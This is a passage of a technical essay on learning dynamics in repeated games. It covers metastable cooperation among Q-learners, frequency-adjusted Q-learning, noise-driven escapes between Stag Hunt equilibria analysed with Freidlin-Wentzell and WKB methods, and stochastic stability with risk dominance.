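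The cooperation can end without an unlikely event. A defection is improbable at any one step, but several are expected over two million steps, and the corrected average includes them. The cooperation is metastable, but it isn't an attractor, so its end isn't an escape from one. The agents drift slowly throughout, mostly in an estimate that has almost no effect on their behaviour. Goll and colleagues therefore advise researchers to examine all the estimates as well as the resulting behaviour.

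They also point out that another player could exploit such cooperation. Suppose the second agent, with Q(C) at 15 and Q(D) at 2.6, now faces a partner who always defects. Cooperating earns it nothing, but Q(C) falls by only 0.2% per step because the agent still expects high future rewards. For about 500 rounds it would keep cooperating more than 95% of the time, and its partner would earn 5 in nearly all of them.

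Whether metastable cooperation appears depends heavily on the starting estimates. Goll and colleagues saw none when the estimates were centred on 25, the value of receiving the highest payoff forever. The likely reason is that every action then returns less than the agent estimated, so the estimate for whichever action it takes falls. The agent becomes less likely to repeat that action and tries the other one, which keeps both estimates reasonably up to date.

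### From stale estimates to oscillations

In the lopsided phase, one agent defects almost all the time. Its partner learns that cooperation is worth 4 and defection is worth 5, so it cooperates 27% of the time. Against this partner, the correct values for the defector are about 9.1 for cooperation and 10.4 for defection, and an agent with those estimates would cooperate about 22% of the time. But the defector's estimate for cooperation is far too low, and correcting it takes tens of thousands of steps because the defector so rarely cooperates.

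Once it has caught up, the defector begins to cooperate, which makes both actions more valuable for its partner. The partner mostly defects, so its estimate for defection rises first and its cooperation falls to nearly zero. This lowers the values the original defector can expect. Its estimate for defection, which it updates more often, drops towards its estimate for cooperation, and it cooperates still more. The agents have swapped roles, and the process repeats with a shorter period.

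The corrected model has the same resting point as the usual ones, with both agents at 22.7%, but the point's stability depends on the discount factor. At a temperature of 1, trajectories spiral into the point for discount factors up to about 0.75. Above that value, they spiral away from it and settle into a lasting cycle, a change called a supercritical Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Above about 0.95, the point becomes a saddle, which attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others. These thresholds change with the temperature.

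A high discount factor probably has this effect because it magnifies how much each change in the partner's behaviour alters the agent's value estimates. If a change permanently raises the expected reward by 1, it raises the long-run value of the agent's best action by 5 at a discount factor of 0.8, but by only 2 at 0.5. The frequently updated estimate then moves further ahead of the other one. These oscillations persist in a model without noise, so they are not quasi-cycles.

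The model reproduces the long cooperative phase, the lopsided phase and the oscillations with roughly the right timescales, but not the exact timing of any one run. Goll and colleagues compared it with individual runs and with averages of five, all at the same learning rate. These comparisons are enough to rule out the usual models, which lack these phases, but they show little about how much the length of the cooperative phase varies between runs.

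If both agents start at exactly 0.9 and the estimates are centred on zero, the agents remain identical in the corrected model. They therefore cannot fall into the lopsided cycle, and they eventually reach the resting point. The preprint's main text gives the time for this as four billion steps, while a figure caption gives 4 × 10⁷, or 40 million. A calculation from the update rule supports the caption, since Q(D) stalls at about −0.7, the gap is 15.7, and cooperation ends after about 39 million steps. The number in the main text appears to be too large by a factor of 100.

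Similar behaviour occurs in other versions of Q-learning. Goll's thesis, *Analysis of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from a Statistical Physics Perspective* (2026), reports the same phenomena in agents that remember the previous round and keep estimates for combinations of both players' actions. Under ε-greedy exploration, unequal updating can turn temporary cooperation into an attractor. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, by Geng and colleagues, analyses a game in which cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2. While both agents cooperate, their occasional exploratory defections slowly raise Q(D) until it passes Q(C). Both then switch to defection and earn almost nothing. Because they now update Q(D) at nearly every step, it soon falls below Q(C) again, and they return to cooperating. With 1% exploration, cooperation is the preferred action 99.5% of the time, according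 to their formula.

The analysis assumes that the two learners have identical estimates, and the effect disappears once exploration exceeds about 29%. Agents are drawn to it if their initial estimates are high enough, whereas high initial estimates prevented the metastable cooperation under Boltzmann exploration, so optimistic starting values are not a general remedy.

### Changing the algorithm to fit the model

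Kaisers and Tuyls noticed the discrepancy in 2010 and responded by changing the algorithm. Their frequency-adjusted Q-learning gives rarely chosen actions larger updates, by replacing the learning rate α with

$$\alpha\,\min\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\pi(a)},\,1\right),$$

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. The agent still updates only the action it took, which happens with probability π(a). As long as π(a) is at least β, the two factors of π(a) cancel, and every estimate moves at the same average rate αβ. The equation of Tuyls and colleagues then describes the algorithm correctly, apart from a slower clock. Garrido-Merchán states the relationship in this form: the equation is exact for frequency-adjusted Q-learning and an approximation for the plain algorithm. The Prisoner's Dilemma runs show that the approximation can fail completely at a learning rate of only 0.01.

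The adjustment makes learning more predictable but slower. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, it should lead both agents to the resting point, whatever the discount factor. Learning slows because the frequent updates shrink by a factor of β. The minimum in the formula keeps any single update from exceeding the ordinary learning rate, but agents still learn the values of actions with probabilities below β too slowly. At a temperature of 0.1, each agent cooperates about once in 22,000 steps at the resting point. To keep the adjustment exact there, β would have to be about 1/22,000, which would make learning about 22,000 times slower.

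The adjustment corrects the average, but it also makes the estimates for rare actions noisier, and the average leaves that noise out. An action that the agent takes 1% of the time gets updates 100 times as large as one it takes nearly always, and each update still rests on a single encounter. If the two actions' rewards vary equally, the rare action's estimate fluctuates with about ten times the standard deviation.

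A result about the adjusted algorithm doesn't automatically apply to ordinary Q-learning, and papers may use the name "Q-learning" for either. *Convergence and Connectivity* (2025), a study of Q-learners on random networks, uses the usual averaged dynamics and cites Leslie and Collins for its algorithm. Goll and colleagues credit Leslie and Collins with the first use of the frequency adjustment. They also list several papers that apply the usual equation to Q-learning without mentioning the difference.

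Frequency adjustment helps someone who uses Q-learning to compute an equilibrium, but someone studying how existing agents, animals or people learn needs a model of the rule they actually follow, including its slow corrections. Goll and colleagues regard both batches and frequency adjustment as treating a symptom, because each agent still faces a partner whose behaviour keeps changing.

### Telling a wrong average from noise

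Agents may stay in one state for a long time and then leave it, although the averaged model has no such state or never lets them leave. A researcher can then check the model's average directly, without waiting for the event, by fixing all the agents' estimates, simulating one update many times from that point, and comparing the mean change with the model's. The repetitions average out the sampling noise but not an error in the model's average. At the start of the two-million-step run, the usual models raise the first agent's Q(D) by 0.058 per step, but the true mean is 0.0058 because that agent defects only one time in ten.

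The next step is to run the corrected model from the same starting estimates. If it also leaves the state after a similar time, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, slow updating is enough to explain the delay. If a discrepancy remains, lowering the learning rate shows whether noise causes it. By the calculation above, the cooperative phase lasts about 19,000 units of rescaled time. Cutting the rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would lengthen the phase from 1.9 million steps to 19 million but leave the rescaled time unchanged. The random timing of the rare defections alone makes individual runs differ by about 27% of the mean at the higher rate and 9% at the lower one.

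Waiting times for noise-driven escapes respond much more strongly. In the Stag Hunt of Geng and colleagues, the rate of jumps falls exponentially with B/α, the batch size divided by the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate tenfold raises the exponential factor in the waiting time to the tenth power.

Changing the batch size is a less reliable test because it alters the average as well as the noise. In the averaged model of Geng and colleagues, an action's estimate moves at a rate proportional to the probability that the action occurs at least once in the batch. In a game with one situation, this probability is 1 − (1 − π)^B, where π is the probability of taking the action and B is the batch size. It equals π for a batch of one, as in the corrected model of Goll and colleagues, and 1 for an infinite batch, as in the model of Barfuss and colleagues. For an action that the agent takes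 1% of the time, it is 47% with a batch of 64 and nearly 100% with a batch of 1,000. If a strange long-lived state disappears when the batch grows, either the change in noise or the change in the average could be responsible.

Varying the temperature has a similar drawback. The time a stale estimate takes to recover grows roughly as e^{g/T}, where g is the gap between the two estimates. Noise-driven escapes over an energy barrier follow the same formula, so an exponential dependence on temperature is not evidence of an escape.

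Noise still matters after the average is corrected. Chance affects the level at which an estimate stalls, and a difference of 0.7 in that level roughly doubles or halves the length of the cooperative phase. Goll and colleagues suggest adding a noise term to their model to predict such durations better. The diffusion approximation that Geng and colleagues built for Q-learners on a network already has both a noise term and a corrected average, which includes the probability of choosing each action. In the Stag Hunt, all-stag and all-hare are both stable even under the corrected average, so only noise can explain why simulated learners with small batches still jump from hare to stag.

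## How noise carries a system from one equilibrium to another, and how long it takes

In the Stag Hunt, how long a population stays at all-stag depends on how many mistakes must happen at once to move it away, and on whether the agents make those mistakes independently.

### Six mistakes in one round

Suppose 20 agents play in rounds. Each agent intends to hunt stag if at least three quarters of the group did so in the previous round, and hare otherwise. Each agent then errs with probability 0.05, independently of the others, and does the opposite.

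If everybody intends to hunt stag and five agents err, the share is exactly 75% and everybody returns to stag. If six err, the share is 70%, and in the next round everybody intends to hunt hare. The probability of exactly k mistakes is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 20, times $0.05^k \times 0.95^{20-k}$:

| Mistakes in one round | Probability |
|---|---|
| 6 | 38,760 × 0.05⁶ × 0.95¹⁴ = 0.000295 |
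| 7 | 77,520 × 0.05⁷ × 0.95¹³ = 0.000031 |
| 8 or more | 0.000003 |
| Total | 0.000329 |

The mean wait is therefore 1/0.000329, or about 3,000 rounds. Returning takes 15 mistakes, so the waits in the two directions differ enormously, which affects which equilibrium prevails in the long run.

With 100 agents, the all-stag equilibrium ends when at least 26 agents err in the same round. There are about 7.0 × 10²³ ways to choose 26 agents, and the probability that exactly those agents err is 0.05²⁶ × 0.95⁷⁴, or about 3.3 × 10⁻³⁶. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 2.3 × 10⁻¹² for exactly 26 mistakes, and adding the cases with more than 26 raises it to 2.7 × 10⁻¹². The mean wait is therefore about 370 billion rounds, which is 120 million times the wait with 20 agents.

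For large N, the probability that a quarter of the agents err in the same round falls roughly as $e^{-0.225N}$, where

$$0.225 = 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.05}+0.75\ln\frac{0.75}{0.95}.$$

Increasing the number of agents from 20 to 100 should then multiply the wait by $e^{0.225\times 80}$, or about 66 million. The exact factor is about twice that, because the exponential omits slower-growing factors and the effect of rounding the threshold to a whole number of agents.

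### Mistakes that agents share

Now suppose the 100 agents form 20 groups of five, and the members of each group always err together, as they might if they were copies of one program that receive the same input. Each agent still errs 5% of the time, so the averaged model does not change. But all-stag now ends when at least six groups err in the same round, which is as likely as at least six mistakes among 20 independent agents. The mean wait falls from 370 billion rounds to about 3,000.

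This population has 100 members but behaves like one of 20. In general, if ρ is the average correlation between two agents' mistakes, the share of agents that err varies as much as it would among

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. In the groups of five, each agent errs together with four of the other 99, so ρ is 4/99 and the effective number is 20. If ρ stays fixed while the population grows, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.05, the error share of a million agents varies as much as that of 20 independent ones.

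The formula matches only the variance, which can be a poor guide to rare events. Suppose the agents err independently, except that in one round out of 1,000 a common fault makes all of them err. The correlation is then about 0.019, and the effective number of agents can be as high as 54. Fifty-four independent agents would stay at all-stag for about three million rounds. The actual mean wait is at most 1,000 rounds, however many agents there are, because a single common fault is enough to move them away from all-stag.

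Population biologists have studied shared noise for longer, and the escape they study is the extinction of a species. *WKB theory of large deviations in stochastic populations* (Assaf and Meerson, 2016) reviews models in which births and deaths are random for each individual and the environment also changes the rates for everyone. Without environmental noise, the mean time to extinction grows exponentially with population size. When the environmental noise is strong and varies quickly, the growth follows only a power law, and when it varies slowly, population size hardly matters. The closest counterpart to the Stag Hunt is a species that dies out once its numbers fall below a threshold. For such a species, strong environmental noise removes nearly all the benefit of a larger population. These results come from models close to the point where the stable state disappears, so the exact growth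 laws may differ elsewhere.

A common shock can also be dangerous without pushing the system over a threshold, because a smaller fluctuation from the individuals' own randomness is then enough to cross it. In one case that Assaf and Meerson describe, births stop for a time $T$, measured in average individual lifetimes, and then resume. If the fluctuation needed for extinction has a probability of about $e^{-S_0}$ in normal conditions, the shock replaces $S_0$ with $2S_0/(1+e^T)$. For $S_0=20$ and $T=2$, the probability rises from about two in a billion to nearly 1%.

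### The escape cost and the most likely path

In the game with rounds, an escape has to happen all at once, because everyone corrects any smaller deviation in the next round. Most learning systems can also drift out gradually, along many possible paths. The mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed a general theory of such escapes around 1970. Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, presents it for a system that follows

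$$dX=b(X)\,dt+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma(X)\,dW.$$

Here b is the drift of the averaged model, dW is Gaussian noise, σ sets its strength in each state, and ε is a small number that scales the noise overall. With N interacting agents, ε is 1/N.

To move at a velocity $\dot x$ other than b, the system needs the noise to supply the difference. Small Gaussian pushes have probabilities that fall exponentially with their squares, and the probabilities of successive pushes multiply. The probability of staying close to a given path for a time T is therefore approximately $e^{-S/\varepsilon}$, with

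$$S=\frac12\int_0^T\left|\sigma^{-1}(\dot x-b(x))\right|^2dt.$$

A path that follows the averaged model has S = 0. Every path out of a basin has a positive S, because it must go against the drift. The smallest value of S among all the paths from the attractor to the basin's edge is the escape cost, and the mean exit time grows as

$$E[\tau]\approx e^{\text{cost}/\varepsilon}.$$

A path's probability falls exponentially with its action divided by ε, so when ε is small, a small difference in action matters greatly. If one path has an action of 1 and another 1.2, then at ε = 0.01 the system is about 500 million times as likely to take the first. Nearly all escapes therefore stay close to the path of least action, even though each happens by chance.

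In one dimension we can find this path by rearranging the square:

$$\frac12\int\frac{(\dot x-b)^2}{\sigma^2}dt=\frac12\int\frac{(\dot x+b)^2}{\sigma^2}dt-2\int\frac{b}{\sigma^2}\,dx.$$

The last term depends only on where the path starts and ends. The other term on the right reaches its minimum of zero when $\dot x=-b$. So the most likely escape path is the noise-free path back to the equilibrium, followed in reverse at the same speed, and its action is twice the integral of |b|/σ² over the distance travelled.

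How unlikely a transition is depends on the whole route, whereas the usual stability analysis measures only how fast a system recovers from a small disturbance. Yan illustrates the difference with a model of plankton and their food supply that has two stable states. The system recovers from a small disturbance almost twice as fast in one state as in the other (0.0927 against 0.0474 per unit of time), but in a long simulation it spent 64% of its time near the state with the slower recovery. The noise in that simulation was too strong for the theory's weak-noise formulas to apply exactly, but weaker noise would have produced too few transitions to count.

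With three or more strategies, the most likely path from one equilibrium to another need not be the reverse of the most likely path back. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Landscape and flux for quantifying global stability and dynamics of game theory*, study a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma among agents who always cooperate, always defect or copy their partner's last move. The drift in their model has a circulating part that no landscape of hills and valleys can represent, so the most likely paths between the two basins differ by direction. The model adds Gaussian noise to the averaged equation, so its barrier heights may differ from those of a real finite population.

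In *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) derive the same exponential law for stochastic gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. The algorithm moves a model's parameters downhill on an error surface, using slopes estimated from random samples. They prove that the mean number of steps to reach the lowest point grows as $e^{E/\eta}$, where η is the step size and E depends on the surface and the noise. Their proof analyses the algorithm's separate steps directly, without first approximating them with a continuous equation. They also ran the algorithm 500 times at each of several step sizes on a surface with three valleys. The logarithm of the mean time grew almost linearly with 1/η, at close to the predicted slope. The test used Gaussian noise, and the theorem excludes the heavy-tailed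 noise that can occur in reinforcement learning.

In their test, the algorithm started in the middle valley and had to reach the lowest one, which was on one side. Some runs first fell into the valley on the other side, which was deeper than the middle one and harder to leave. Those runs determined the mean time, so an estimate based only on the height of the direct barrier would have been too short.

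What the cost measures depends on how the noise becomes small. If the 20 stag hunters make mistakes less and less often, the probability of escape is proportional to the sixth power of the error rate, and the cost is the number of mistakes needed, which is six. Cutting the error rate from 0.05 to 0.005 lengthens the wait from 3,000 rounds to 1.75 billion. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a Stag Hunt in which the whole population can be approximated by a two-state process when mistakes are rare. If the error rate stays fixed while the population grows, the cost is instead the 0.225 per agent calculated earlier. Sandholm and Staudigl (2015), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, prove the basic result for large populations and note that it is considerably harder than the one for rare mistakes.

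Their result applies to populations that a few strategy shares describe completely. Agents that each carry their own continuous state, such as a set of value estimates, are harder to treat because the number of variables grows with N. Monmarché points out that the classical theory does not cover his interacting particles for this reason, and that most of its results still had no counterpart for them in 2025.

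### Adding up the steps

Many models change by one agent at a time, and for these the cost is easy to calculate. Let n be the number of agents who have left the equilibrium. At each step n rises by one with probability f(n), falls by one with probability b(n), and otherwise stays the same. Let h(n) be the mean time to get from n to n + 1 for the first time. The population either moves forward directly or first falls back to n − 1 and has to climb again, which gives

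$$h(n)=\frac{1}{f(n)}+\frac{b(n)}{f(n)}\,h(n-1).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the waiting time by about b/f. Over the whole climb these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

$$\ln E[\tau]\approx\sum_n\ln\frac{b(n)}{f(n)}.$$

The sum runs from the attractor to the edge of the basin.

Suppose that at each step one of the 20 stag hunters, chosen at random, makes the better reply with probability 0.95 and errs otherwise. When n of them are hunting hare, the probability of gaining another hare hunter is f = 0.05(20 − n)/20 and the probability of losing one is b = 0.95n/20, so b/f = 19n/(20 − n).

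| Hare hunters n | b/f | Mean number of revisions to reach n + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 41 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 109 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 389 |
| 4 | 4.8 | 1,871 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 11,876 |

The total is about 14,300 revisions, or 715 per agent. The last step takes more than four fifths of that time. Once a sixth agent hunts hare, hare is the better reply, and the population moves quickly to the other equilibrium.

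For 100 agents the same calculation gives about 21 billion revisions per agent, compared with 370 billion rounds when everyone moves together. The exponent is the same in both versions, 0.225N, because the sum of the log ratios approaches

$$N\int_{0.05}^{0.25}\ln\frac{19q}{1-q}\,dq=0.225N,$$

where q is the share of hare hunters. The remaining factor of 18 belongs to the prefactor, the slowly varying quantity in front of the exponential.

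The escape itself is quick, although the mean wait for it is 21 billion revisions per agent. Under the averaged model, a deviation from the usual 5% of hare hunters shrinks by a factor of e each time agents revise once on average. Along the most likely escape path, the deviation grows at the same rate. With 100 agents, an ordinary deviation is about two percentage points and the threshold is 20 points away, so growing from one to the other takes ln 10, or about 2.3, revisions per agent.

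### Why a long calm period is uninformative

In the version with rounds, the probability of escape is the same in every round. Even after the 20 agents have hunted stag for 10,000 rounds, the probability that the next round's mistakes make them abandon it is still 0.000329. Waiting times therefore vary widely. A tenth of populations escape within about 320 rounds, and one in twenty lasts longer than 9,100.

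When agents revise one at a time, successive states depend on one another, but the waiting time is still nearly exponential. *Metastability for systems of interacting neurons* (2020) gives general conditions for this. From anywhere in the basin, the system must soon either leave the basin or return to a central region. Once there, its behaviour must usually stop depending on where it started long before it leaves the basin. Each excursion is then almost independent of the earlier ones. Monmarché proves that, for the particles he studies, the difference from an exact exponential distribution shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/N as N grows.

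Assaf and Meerson describe the same fact in terms of the populations that have not yet escaped. After a short settling period, the distribution of states among them keeps its shape while their number falls as $e^{-t/\tau}$. A population that has survived for a million rounds therefore has the same distribution of states as one that settled recently.

This assumes that the escape rate is known and constant. If it is unknown, a long calm period is evidence that it is low. The rate may also change while the behaviour looks the same. During the Q-learners' two million steps of cooperation, their estimates for defection slowly caught up, so their risk of defecting rose.

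### Why adding Gaussian noise is not enough

A diffusion approximation seems a natural repair for an averaged model, because it puts Gaussian noise back in. For a chain that moves one step at a time, the drift is f − b and the variance per step is f + b. By the one-dimensional formula, each step away from the attractor then adds

$$\frac{2(b-f)}{b+f}$$

to the exponent, whereas the correct amount is ln(b/f). When backward steps are three times as likely as forward ones, the diffusion approximation gives 1 and the correct value is ln 3, or 1.0986. Over 200 steps, the exponents are 200 and 219.7. The difference looks small, but e^19.7 is about 370 million, and the predicted exit time is too short by that factor.

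| b/f at every step | True exponent over 200 steps | Diffusion exponent | Predicted exit time is too short by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 19.06 | 19.05 | 1.01 |
| 1.5 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 138.6 | 133.3 | 200 |
| 3 | 219.7 | 200.0 | 370 million |

Let u = (b − f)/(b + f) be the relative strength of the drift. Then ln(b/f) = 2(u + u³/3 + u⁵/5 + …), and the error arises because the diffusion approximation keeps only the first term. The missing terms are all positive when the drift opposes the escape, so in these chains the approximation always overestimates how often escapes occur.

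*Extinction times for birth-death processes* (Doering, Sargsyan and Sander, 2005) demonstrated the problem with a model of an infection. Infected people recover at rate 1, and each infects others at a rate Λ times the share of the population that is susceptible. If Λ is above 1, the infection persists in the averaged model, but in a finite population it eventually dies out. The paper compared the diffusion approximation with an exact formula and reported that, for 1,000 people, the approximation gave an extinction time about 10 million times too short. It did not state the value of Λ for that comparison. At Λ = 3, its formulas imply a factor of about 7 billion. At Λ = 1.1, the two times agree to within half a percent, but the infection also dies out much sooner.

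The diffusion approximation is safe for calculating an exit time if the relative drift u is much smaller than $N^{-1/3}$ along the entire route, because the accumulated error is of order Nu³. For N = 1,000, the drift must be well below 10%. In *Extinction Rates for Fluctuation-Induced Metastabilities*, Kessler and Shnerb show that the approximation holds for fluctuations of up to about $N^{2/3}$ around a stable population of size N, while an escape typically needs a fluctuation proportional to N. In their example of 100 individuals that reproduce singly and annihilate in pairs, the approximation describes the probabilities well between 100 and 70 individuals but fails for smaller populations.

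The direction of the error is less predictable if the noise has a fixed variance, measured at the attractor. In the example of Kessler and Shnerb, the resulting bell curve makes extinction far too likely, with an exponent of 33 instead of 61. In the Stag Hunt it makes an escape far too unlikely. For 100 agents that err together in rounds, the number of mistakes has mean 5 and standard deviation 2.2. A normal distribution with these values gives a mean wait of about 4 × 10²⁰ rounds, a billion times too long. The true distribution has a longer tail on the side of many mistakes. For agents who revise one at a time, the three exponents are:

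| Model of the noise | Exponent per agent |
|---|---|
| Individual random steps | 0.225 |
| Gaussian, with a variance that depends on the state | 0.195 |
| Gaussian, with the variance fixed at its value near all-stag | 0.421 |

All three models have the same drift and almost the same everyday fluctuations, so they would be hard to tell apart in a simulation that covers only ordinary behaviour.

A diffusion approximation still works well for ordinary fluctuations. It also works where the drift neither corrects nor enlarges an error. Yu and Li (2017) reach this conclusion in *Applications of WKB and Fokker-Planck methods in analyzing population extinction* by comparing several population models, because a population without a restoring drift goes extinct through ordinary fluctuations that add up. The rock-paper-scissors learners with a neutral centre are a similar case.

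### The WKB method

A more accurate method starts from the probabilities of the individual states. Physicists call it WKB, after Wentzel, Kramers and Brillouin, who developed it for quantum mechanics (this Wentzel is not the mathematician who worked with Freidlin). Long before an escape, the probability π(n) of finding the population in state n hardly changes, so the flows into and out of each state balance:

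$$0=f(n-1)\pi(n-1)+b(n+1)\pi(n+1)-[f(n)+b(n)]\,\pi(n).$$

The WKB method looks for a solution of the form $\pi(n)=e^{-NS(n/N)}$, where S is a smooth function. If p is the slope of S, moving one step outwards multiplies the probability by $e^{-p}$ and moving one step inwards multiplies it by $e^{p}$. Since f and b change little from one state to the next, the balance becomes

$$f\,(e^{p}-1)+b\,(e^{-p}-1)=0.$$

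One solution is p = 0, which corresponds to the averaged model. The other is p = ln(b/f), the correct contribution of each step to the exponent of the exit time. Summing these contributions from the attractor to the edge gives the exponent.

The diffusion approximation replaces $e^{p}$ by 1 + p + p²/2 and $e^{-p}$ by 1 − p + p²/2, which is accurate only when neighbouring states have nearly equal probabilities. If b/f = 3, each state is a third as likely as the one before it, but the quadratic formula for $e^{-p}$ gives 0.50 instead of 0.33.

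*On continuum approximations of continuous-time discrete-state stochastic processes of large system size*, Yu and Li's reply to Doering and colleagues, argues that the error comes from stopping at the second-order term and that a few more terms are enough. The example supports this. Keeping terms up to the fourth order gives an exponent of 1.090 per step and reduces the error over 200 steps from a factor of 370 million to about 5. Stopping at the third order, however, gives 1.27 and makes the error larger than at second order. Yu and Li also cite a theorem by Pawula that such an expansion must either stop at the second term or have infinitely many terms. A four-term equation can be a useful approximation, but it therefore does not describe a genuine random process.

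Assaf and Mobilia (2010), in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, applied the WKB method to games with two strategies. For games of the Hawk-Dove type, they calculated how long a finite population of imitators keeps both strategies. The simple WKB solution fails when only a few users of a strategy remain, because f and b then change by a large fraction at each step. They therefore solved the balance equation separately near each end and joined each result to the WKB solution where both were valid, which gave them the prefactor as well as the exponent.

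One of the imitation rules they studied is the Fermi rule, under which an agent copies another with a probability that rises smoothly with the difference in their payoffs. Let a and b be a first-strategy player's payoffs against the first and second strategies, and c and d a second-strategy player's payoffs against the same two. The mean time for the first strategy to take over then grows as

$$\sqrt N\,\exp\!\left[\frac{wN(c-a)^2}{2(c-a+b-d)}\right].$$

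The parameter w, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly payoffs affect imitation. In one example, with payoffs a = 0.1, b = 0.7, c = 0.6 and d = 0.2, the exponent is wN/8. For w = 0.2 and N = 1,000 agents, the exponent is 25 and the exponential factor is 7 × 10¹⁰. Doubling the population squares that factor. The method requires a large exponent, so it does not apply when wN is small and the strategies compete almost neutrally. Where the method applied, its predictions agreed closely with numerical solutions of the full equations for several imitation rules. Those solutions used the same rules as the theory, so they test the approximation, not whether real learners behave this way.

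Assaf and Mobilia also compared their method with the diffusion approximation by calculating the probability that ten agents using one strategy take over a population of 150 in a game of the Stag Hunt type. The WKB predictions stayed close to the exact values, while the diffusion approximation became worse as w increased. Its errors become exponentially large once w exceeds roughly $N^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.19 here. Replacing the ratio of drift to noise with a straight line, a common further simplification, lowers this limit to about $N^{-1/2}$, or 0.08.

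Under the Fermi rule, however, this cruder version happens to give the correct exponent, because ln(b/f) is itself linear. Assaf and Mobilia call this a coincidence without general implications. A researcher who tests a diffusion approximation only on the Fermi rule could easily conclude that it works for escapes in general.

With more than two strategies, the balance equation seldom has an analytical solution. Assaf and Meerson describe how researchers then compute the most likely escape path numerically and add up the action along it. This gives the exponent without simulating any escapes, but usually not the prefactor, so it predicts how the exit time grows with the population more reliably than the exit time itself.

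## Which equilibrium holds in the long run

In the Stag Hunt with 20 agents who play in rounds and err 5% of the time, all-stag ends when at least six agents err in the same round, which takes about 3,000 rounds on average. All-hare ends only when at least 15 agents err in the same round. The probability of this is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ per round, so all-hare lasts 2.7 × 10¹⁵ rounds on average. Over a very long run, the agents intend to hunt stag in about one round in 900 billion, wherever they started. Halving the error rate makes that share about 600 times smaller. As the error rate goes to zero, the share of time at all-hare approaches 100%, although every agent earns 3 there instead of the 4 it would earn at all-stag.

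A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not go to zero as the noise does. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. In 1993, Young applied it to finite populations that learn to play a game, and Kandori, Mailath and Rob did so separately in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*. Without errors, such a population stays at the first strict equilibrium it reaches. If errors can take it from any state to any other, it has exactly one long-run distribution over states.

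### Counting errors

Young's method finds the stochastically stable states without simulating anything:

1. Switch off the errors and list the attractors.
2. For each ordered pair of attractors, find the least number of errors that takes the population from one to the other.
3. Pick an attractor as the destination. Give every other attractor one outgoing transition, so that all routes lead to the destination. This is a tree. Add up its errors, and find the cheapest tree for that destination.
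4. Repeat for every destination. The attractors with the lowest total are stochastically stable.

With two attractors, each tree is a single transition. In the Stag Hunt, the tree leading to all-hare has a resistance of 6 and the tree leading to all-stag has a resistance of 15, so all-hare holds in the long run.

With three attractors the result can be less obvious. Suppose the least numbers of errors are:

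| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 4 | 7 |
| **B** | 1 | – | 3 |
| **C** | 5 | 6 | – |

A is selected in the long run because the tree leading to it requires the fewest errors. That tree uses B→A and C→A and requires six errors in total, whereas the best tree to C uses A→B and B→C and requires seven, and the best tree to B requires nine. Each visit to C lasts longer than a visit to A, because leaving C takes at least five errors and leaving A takes only four. But a population that leaves A usually lands in B, and from B it nearly always returns to A.

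The method works because the long-run probability of a state is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of its transition probabilities. If errors have probability ε, a tree with k errors contributes about ε^k, so for small ε the tree with the fewest errors outweighs the rest. In the example, the probabilities of A, C and B are roughly in the ratio ε⁶ : ε⁷ : ε⁹. At an error rate of 1%, A gets about 99% of the time.

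### Risk dominance

For symmetric games with two actions there is a simple rule. Let a and b be the payoffs of the first action against the first and second actions, and c and d those of the second action. If a > c and d > b, everyone using the same action is an equilibrium, whichever action it is. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, use the standard definition, under which the first equilibrium is risk-dominant if

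$$a-c>d-b.$$

The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where an agent loses more by deviating alone. In the Stag Hunt, a lone deviator loses 1 at all-stag and 3 at all-hare, so all-hare is risk-dominant. Equivalently, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who picks each action with equal probability. Against such a partner, hare earns 3 and stag earns 2 on average.

The first action is the better reply once its share of the population exceeds (d − b)/[(a − c) + (d − b)], which is 3/4 for stag. The risk-dominant equilibrium therefore has the larger basin and takes more errors to leave. It is selected if all errors are equally likely and the population is large enough that rounding doesn't matter. This holds even if the other equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives everyone a higher payoff.

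The result also holds under one natural change to the noise. Under logit choice, an agent picks an action that lowers its payoff by d with probability of about e^(−d/η), where η is the noise level, so errors that lose more payoff are rarer. The difficulty of an escape is then measured by the total payoff agents give up along the way. For the Stag Hunt, this total is 0.125 per agent for leaving all-stag and 1.125 for leaving all-hare. The ratio is nine to one, compared with three to one when we count errors, so all-hare is still selected.

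### Agents that like risk

Hare wins because it is safe, so the agents' attitude to risk should affect the outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues work out how. At each step one randomly chosen agent revises its action. It values an uncertain payoff R at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta R}\big]$$

instead of at its mean. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes and a negative β to bad ones. The agent then usually takes the action it values more, and the noise is its occasional choice of the other one, either at a fixed error rate or by the logit rule.

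For the Stag Hunt, their formula for the share of stag hunters that makes stag the better choice becomes

$$x^*=\frac{e^{3\beta}-1}{e^{4\beta}-1}.$$

As β approaches zero, this threshold is 75%, as before. It is 97% at β = −1 and 36% at β = 1. At β = 1, in a group of 20, leaving all-stag takes 13 errors and leaving all-hare takes 8, so all-stag is selected. With a fixed error rate, selection switches from all-hare to all-stag at β ≈ 0.61, where an agent considers an even chance of 4 or nothing as good as a certain 3. This is a strong taste for risk, since the gamble is worth only 2 on average. Under the logit rule, the switch happens at about β = 0.90.

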